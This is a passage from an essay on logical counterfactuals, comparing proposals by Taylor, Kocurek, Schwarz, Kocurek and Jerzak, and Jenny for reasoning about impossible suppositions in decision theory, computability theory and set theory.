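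The standard remedy is to force the agent to try each action occasionally. *Musings on Exploration* objects that some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downwards near the ground, are not worth trying even once. Garrabrant adds a problem resembling Newcomb's, in which the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if its own inductor was confident it would take the five. The inductor can't predict when the agent will experiment, so the larger reward doesn't depend on which bill the agent takes in an experiment. The agent learns that the ten is worth more, settles on it and loses the larger reward.

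Running the experiments in an early, less informed stage of the inductor does not solve the problem either. The later stages learn which action the agent takes, so considering the alternative again means conditioning on a known falsehood. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones. If he is right, counterfactual expectations have all these faults too.

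### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, has proposed two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its own source code and then takes action X, although it felt that it could have taken Y. Later it runs the code and finds that the code returns X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a possible world in which the same code returns Y, and that world is contradictory.

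On the first alternative, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the robot's actions and observations, and no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before acting, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can look for material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 10" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Afterwards, it knows that it did not take Y. Every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is then trivially true, and the robot has no further use for them.

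Like DragonGod, Taylor relies on the agent's ignorance, but Taylor does not claim that the conditionals describe what would be the case. No set C(A) is then the right one, so the locality requirement has nothing to apply to. The conditionals can still be judged by how well a robot does when it acts on them, and Taylor accepts that it sometimes does not do well. The robot may become sure that it will take X before it has compared the actions. It then knows that taking Y would lead to disaster, in the trivial sense, and takes X for that reason. Taylor thinks a nonrealist would probably need something like Nesov's rule to prevent this, and would then be exposed to Troll Bridge.

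One reader defended logical counterfactuals against Taylor by arguing that a counterfactual contradicts only what actually happened, not itself, so we can explore it in a sandbox, separate from our beliefs about reality. Taylor replied that the contradiction arises inside the sandbox. We suppose that the code returns Y, but anyone can run the code there and see that it returns X. The reader answered that this happens only if the agent knows its exact code, the world is deterministic, and the agent has to examine the hypothesis in full detail. In Taylor's view, determinism and known source code are the reason to consider impossible worlds in the first place.

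DragonGod's special arrows create a sandbox of this kind, which is safe as long as nobody runs the code in it. But the agent has to do some calculations there to learn anything about the consequences of Y, so it needs a rule for which ones to leave out. Not knowing the answer doesn't give it that rule.

Taylor held the nonrealist view for some time but came to doubt it, mainly because an action may be undetermined for the robot but already determined for an observer with a faster computer. The robot can compare X with Y, but the observer knows that the robot will take X, so every conditional about Y is trivially true for the observer, who therefore cannot tell the robot that Y would be better. Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, on which a robot that took Y would have had different source code.

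## Can a possible hypothesis stand in for the impossible one?

Taylor's second alternative replaces the impossible supposition with a possible one. The robot's program could not have returned Y, but the robot could have been running another program. If A is possible, C(A) can be closed under classical logic without containing every sentence, so explosion is not a problem. Locality can still fail, because something must have caused the robot to run a different program, and that program may also behave differently in other situations. The replacement may therefore change facts that we wanted to keep, or leave some unchanged that should have been different.

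### Whichever function the agent uses

Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 17. The number 17 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, since another ball might have come up. Kocurek points out a similar ambiguity in "the agent's decision function". If the phrase names one particular function, then "the agent's decision function returns two boxes" is impossible whenever it is false. If the phrase means whichever function the agent would be using, the sentence is contingent, because she could have used a different one.

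Write δ for the function she actually uses, δ̂ for whichever function she would be using, and P(s || A) for the probability of state s on the supposition that A were so. The contingent version of functional decision theory is then:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s || δ̂ returns a) · u(a, s)

Kocurek thinks this version gives the verdicts that the theory's defenders want. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had used a different function, the predictor would have examined that function and made a different prediction, so the agent takes one box. In another standard case, some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't depend on which function the smoker uses, so we hold it fixed, and she may as well smoke.

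Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, had already suggested the contingent supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This would matter in a case Schwarz also gives, in which a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the function returned "no child", the father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. Schwarz concludes that the theory tells him to have a child. The contingent supposition concerns only what kind of agent the man is, not what his father chose, so he can suppose that he remains childless without supposing that he doesn't exist.

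That seems an improvement, but the same narrowing can remove links that functional decision theorists want to keep. Schwarz describes a prisoner and her clone who must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose the prisoner had been the kind of agent who stays silent. If we trace this difference to the genes she shares with her clone, the clone would have stayed silent too, and silence looks best. If we trace it to something that happened to her alone, the clone's choice stays as it was, and confessing saves her one year if the clone is silent or five if the clone confesses. Both hypotheses are possible, and both are consistent with "my function returns silence".

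We also need to know which other function she would have used. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* says we should look for a function f′ that returns b and resembles the original f in certain ways, then put f′ wherever a linked process used f. The post doesn't specify what those ways are. Schwarz asks a related question about the impossible version, namely whether we may hold a function's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it returns a different answer to one problem.

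Suppose an agent will turn down a good bet tomorrow, and the function most similar to hers that accepts a poor bet today would also accept tomorrow's. If we let her other answers change, today's poor bet looks attractive because of the money she would make tomorrow. Holding her other answers fixed prevents this, but then we are supposing a function with an exception for a single case.

### Agents who are certain of their function

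For some agents, the contingent reading brings us back to the impossible one. Kocurek calls the condition Counterfactual Robustness. In slightly simplified notation:

P(δ̂ = δ || δ̂ returns a) = P(δ̂ = δ || δ returns a) = 1

An agent who meets this condition remains certain that she uses δ, whether she supposes that her function returns a or that δ does. The two suppositions then amount to the same thing:

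1. Suppose that her function returns a. Her function is δ, so δ returns a.
2. Suppose instead that δ returns a. Her function is δ, so her function returns a.
3. Each supposition makes the other certain, so both give every state the same probability.

Step 3 assumes that two antecedents are interchangeable if each makes the other certain, a principle Kocurek considers modest. If δ in fact returns something other than a, the agent is again reasoning from an impossibility. She also violates Nolan's closeness condition, because she chooses an impossible world where δ returns a over possible worlds where she uses another function.

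Kocurek thinks few people meet the condition, since most of us don't know what function describes our decisions. A person might come close after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents with access to their source code, and functional decision theory was developed for such agents.

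But certainty about one's own code is not enough for Counterfactual Robustness, which also requires that the certainty survive the counterfactual supposition. Someone who is certain that she is in London can suppose that she is in Paris, and she doesn't keep her certainty about London while doing so. In the same way, a program that is certain it runs δ can suppose that it runs something else. Holding the certainty fixed under the supposition is a choice, and Taylor chooses not to.

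### Source code that depends on the policy

Taylor distinguishes source code from a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. The same code can't produce two policies. If the robot's policy were to take Y on seeing that its code is A, its code could not be A, because A returns X in that situation. The code would have to be something else, say B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked.

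Taylor concludes that the original question contained a mistake. The robot asked what would have happened if it had read code A and then taken Y, but a robot with that policy would never have read code A. Its action would instead depend on how its policy responds to reading B. What the robot sees therefore depends on its whole policy, including actions it has not yet taken, and not only on its earlier actions, as we usually assume. Taylor accepts that this makes the analysis harder.

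This supposition doesn't require any mathematical truth to change, but it does require a different history. If the code had been B, programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects the difference to trace back eventually to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics, or to a different position for the agent in the world.

The approach blocks the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Those proofs rely on the agent's code returning 5, but an agent that took the ten would have had different code, so the proofs don't establish what it would have received. Taylor therefore sees no need for Nesov's rule. Troll Bridge may remain a problem, because one way to get different code is to insert a special exception, and a troll could count that exception as a dumb reason for crossing.

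Demski objected that the most likely world with different code may differ from ours in ways that should be irrelevant. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times and has learned that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A world containing a program that goes right even after this experience might be one where such choices are extremely rare and going right usually yields 100. The agent would then go right because of a payoff that doesn't exist in its own world. If the payoffs don't depend on the choice, the counterfactual violates locality even though it contains no contradiction.

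Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger. An agent that keeps its code fixed has to suppose that a perfect maximiser goes right when left has the higher payoff, and it is easier to believe that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. But Taylor conceded that the worlds where it isn't one might be odd in a problematic way. Both suppositions are awkward, and showing that one is less strange doesn't ensure that it gives the right payoffs.

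A reader suggested making the smallest possible edit to the code, replacing A with A′, which differs only in that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to carry out the idea. It prevents unrelated changes in the agent's behaviour, but we must still decide when the edit took place. In Newcomb's problem, the edit changes the prediction only if it was made before the predictor read the code. If it was made afterwards, the agent takes both boxes.

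*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* finds possible alternatives another way, by erasing information until more than one action is consistent with what remains. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Every value of p is possible, and p = 0 pays the most.

It is possible to erase too much information. Suppose that an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget that the agent prefers more money, we no longer know what either choice would lead to. The post recommends choosing a policy for all three decisions at once, which works here. In general, though, someone has to judge which information the outcome doesn't depend on before we can erase it.

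### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Keeping the impossible supposition also raises a problem for expected utility, which is a weighted average whose weights must obey the laws of probability. Schwarz doubts that the weights obey these laws when an agent supposes that her function returns something it does not. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could not rely on 0 and 1 being different, but those axioms entail that her supposition is false.

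If A is the supposition, she therefore has P(A) = 1. She also ought to have P(not-A) = 1, because by the laws of probability, whatever follows from a certainty is certain too. But the same laws require the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, and these add up to 2. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences. The theorem assumes that suppositions preserve the laws of probability.

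Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here. When a theorist states the laws of probability, "not-A" means that A is not true. When an agent entertains a contradiction, "not-A" is a sentence in her own language, which she may be interpreting non-classically. Kocurek writes −A for the theorist's negation and ¬A for the agent's, and also uses separate symbols for the two kinds of "and" and "or".

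For example, suppose the agent divides her confidence equally between two scenarios, one in which A and ¬A are both true and one in which only A is.

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| ¬A (her "not") | 1/2 |
| −A (the theorist's "not") | 0 |

The probabilities of A and −A add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. Those of A and ¬A add up to 3/2, which breaks no law because the laws don't apply to her "not", ¬. Similarly, someone who reasons with intuitionistic logic can doubt "A or ¬A", while the theorist gives probability 1 to "A or −A".

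This answers the worry about coherence, but the scenarios are no longer closed under classical reasoning in the agent's language, a drawback that other proposals share. The laws of probability also don't determine which scenarios deserve weight, so an agent in Newcomb's problem who supposes that her function returns "two boxes" can be coherent whether she expects box B to be full or empty.

### Changing what the words mean

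Kocurek uses the distinction between the two languages to explain where such scenarios come from. When people suppose something impossible, they reinterpret some of the words they use to state it. Kocurek and Jerzak develop the idea from cases outside logic. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" to require that a body clear its orbital neighbourhood, and Pluto lost its status. If we hold the new definition fixed, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too" is false, because moving Pluto would not clear the orbits of other bodies. If we instead let the meaning of "planet" change to cover Pluto, the sentence is true.

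Kocurek and Jerzak's formal account evaluates each sentence at a pair of a possible world and an interpretation of the words. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B is true at all the closest pairs where A is true. Every world in the account is possible, though some are described in unusual ways. If we hold all the meanings fixed, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true again. Kocurek and Jerzak think this explains why both sides of the debate about vacuism have seemed right.

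This account can avoid explosion because a contradiction in reinterpreted words need not imply anything else. Locality depends on which pairs count as closest. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that, for a simple language with "not", "and", "or", "if", possibility and counterfactuals, their account validates exactly the same arguments as the theory of impossible worlds. Without further restrictions, both theories treat different counterfactuals as logically unrelated, so we may either accept or reject "if 2 + 2 were 5, Paris would still be the capital of France".

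Newcomb's problem shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Let "f" name the agent's decision function, and suppose counterfactually that f returns "two boxes". Merely giving the name "f" to a different function leaves box B full, just as reinterpreting "bus" to mean the train leaves the fare at 40 dollars. To get an empty box, we must also move to a world where the predictor examined an agent who uses the newly named function, which brings back the contingent hypothesis. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and concedes that the problem therefore "lingers".

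Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which ways of ranking or connecting impossible hypotheses bring the highest payoffs across a range of typical situations. This might produce useful habits, but it would not give an agent a reason to trust the ranking in a situation unlike those it had learned from.

### What an oracle would make computable

Computer scientists have an exact theory of one kind of impossible supposition. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm decides the validity problem, which asks whether a given sentence of predicate logic (the logic of "every" and "some") is true under all interpretations. No algorithm decides the halting problem either, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science: The Case of Relative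 Computability*, considers what would be so if one did:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, there would be an algorithm that decides which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Computability theorists accept the first and reject the second, although both antecedents are impossible. They give a machine an oracle for one problem, like the halting oracle that Slepnev's agent needs, and ask what else the machine could then solve. If it could solve another problem, that problem is reducible to the one in the oracle.

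With an oracle for the halting problem, for example, a machine can decide whether a sentence of predicate logic is valid. It writes a program that searches for a proof of the sentence and stops on finding one, then uses the oracle to check whether that program stops. The sentence is valid exactly when it does. The reduction also works in reverse, because for every program there is a sentence that is valid exactly when the program stops. But the oracle is not enough to decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Deciding that would also settle which machines with the same oracle stop, and no machine with the oracle can decide that.

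Jenny turns this into an account of counterfactuals in the style of Stalnaker and Lewis. Each "world" is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. The collection must include every problem reducible to one of its members and, for any two members, the task of answering both. One world is closer to ours than another if the other's collection contains all of its problems and more. The closest world where the halting problem is decidable therefore contains only the problems reducible to it.

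This account does very well on both requirements. Each world obeys classical logic, so nothing explodes. For each undecidable problem that is reducible to the halting problem, let D(A) contain the claim that the problem is decidable and the negation of that claim. All other facts about decidability stay the same, so two-way locality holds. We also learn exactly what changes inside D(A), which we couldn't learn from the two requirements alone. Stephen Kleene and Emil Post found pairs of undecidable problems in which neither is reducible to the other, and on Jenny's account we can suppose that either one is decidable without affecting the other.

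Jenny criticises attempts to read these conditionals as claims about the word "decidable". The smallest change in meaning that made the word apply to the validity problem would add only that problem. If the word must also apply to the halting problem, that is because the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem, so the change in meaning presupposes the dependence it was meant to explain. Kocurek and Jerzak's account differs because it changes the words' meanings without making the conditional about words, but it too needs facts about reducibility to determine which interpretation is closest.

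### Is an oracle really impossible?

One might object that none of these suppositions is impossible. The philosopher Agustín Rayo suggested to Jenny that "if the validity problem were decidable" is shorthand for "if we had an oracle for the validity problem". An oracle might violate the laws of nature, but a device or deity that has all the answers does not seem contradictory. A more cautious version of the objection leaves out the oracle and relies only on the ordinary mathematical truth that there is an algorithm for deciding the halting problem when given complete information about the validity problem.

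Jenny grants that this version picks out the right relation, but denies that it explains how people understand the subject. Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook, from which a generation of mathematicians learned the theory, introduces reducibility by asking what we could calculate if we had a method for calculating something else. Rogers uses this intuitive idea to argue that a narrower definition leaves out some genuine cases, and only then introduces oracles. An oracle supplies answers, whereas the original idea supposes that an algorithm could calculate them.

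This is fair evidence about how mathematicians learn the idea, but it doesn't show that they need the impossible supposition afterwards. Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, accepts that the antecedents are impossible and still sees no threat to vacuism. Dohrn thinks theorists find the first conditional true because there is a good argument from its antecedent to its consequent that doesn't depend on whether the antecedent is possible. The argument's other premise is that a certain procedure turns answers about validity into answers about halting, which is true whether or not the validity problem is decidable. Such an argument can guide research even if every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true.

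The objection helps anyone who wants to know what belongs to C(A), because a possible hypothesis gives the same results as the impossible one. But the choice of hypothesis matters. Jenny also considers a Zeus machine, which takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could settle the validity problem by listing every valid sentence. It could also settle other problems whose answers an ordinary machine could list in infinite time, including pairs in which neither problem is reducible to the other. Supposing that a Zeus machine can settle one problem in such a pair therefore means supposing that the other can be settled too. Oracles and Zeus machines are both free of contradiction, but only the oracle is local in the required way.

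### A hypothesis that leaves arithmetic alone

The continuum hypothesis is another exact case. It is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it, both assuming that the axioms are consistent. We can therefore suppose that the hypothesis is false, keep all the axioms and reason classically without reaching a contradiction.

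Independence from the axioms prevents explosion, but it doesn't ensure locality. In Eisenstat's universe, C(A) was consistent but contained the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". Arithmetic survives the failure of the continuum hypothesis for a further reason, which lies in Cohen's method of proof:

1. Start with a structure that satisfies the axioms of set theory.
2. Add so many new sets of whole numbers that the continuum hypothesis fails.
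3. Add no new whole numbers, and leave addition and multiplication as they were.

A sentence of arithmetic is only about whole numbers, addition and multiplication, so it has the same truth value before and after the change. If the original structure contains the ordinary whole numbers, C(A) can be everything true in the enlarged one. C(A) is then closed under classical logic and contains every arithmetical truth and no arithmetical falsehood. The supposition that the continuum hypothesis is false settles less within set theory, because it doesn't determine whether the set of real numbers has the second uncountable size, the third or a much later one.

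### Why a false equation is different

Neither method helps with 2 + 2 = 5. PA refutes that equation, so no structure satisfies both PA and the equation. PA also proves that the fare program returns "train" for 40 and 55, so it returns "train" in every structure that satisfies PA, even one with extra, infinitely large numbers.

Cohen could leave arithmetic unchanged because the continuum hypothesis is not a sentence of arithmetic. A claim about what a program returns can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, so supposing it false changes arithmetic itself. We could drop some axioms and describe a structure in which the altered claim holds, as Baron and colleagues did with multiplication, but then we face the objection that we are no longer talking about the natural numbers.

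Supposing that a machine has an oracle doesn't change a program's output either. The answers to the halting problem are already fixed, and letting a machine consult them doesn't change them. The fare program doesn't need an oracle, and its output is the same in every one of Jenny's worlds. A machine that consulted a faulty oracle listing "bus" for fares of 40 and 55 would print "bus", but it would be running a different program. We would also have to decide again whether the copy on the second computer consults the faulty list.
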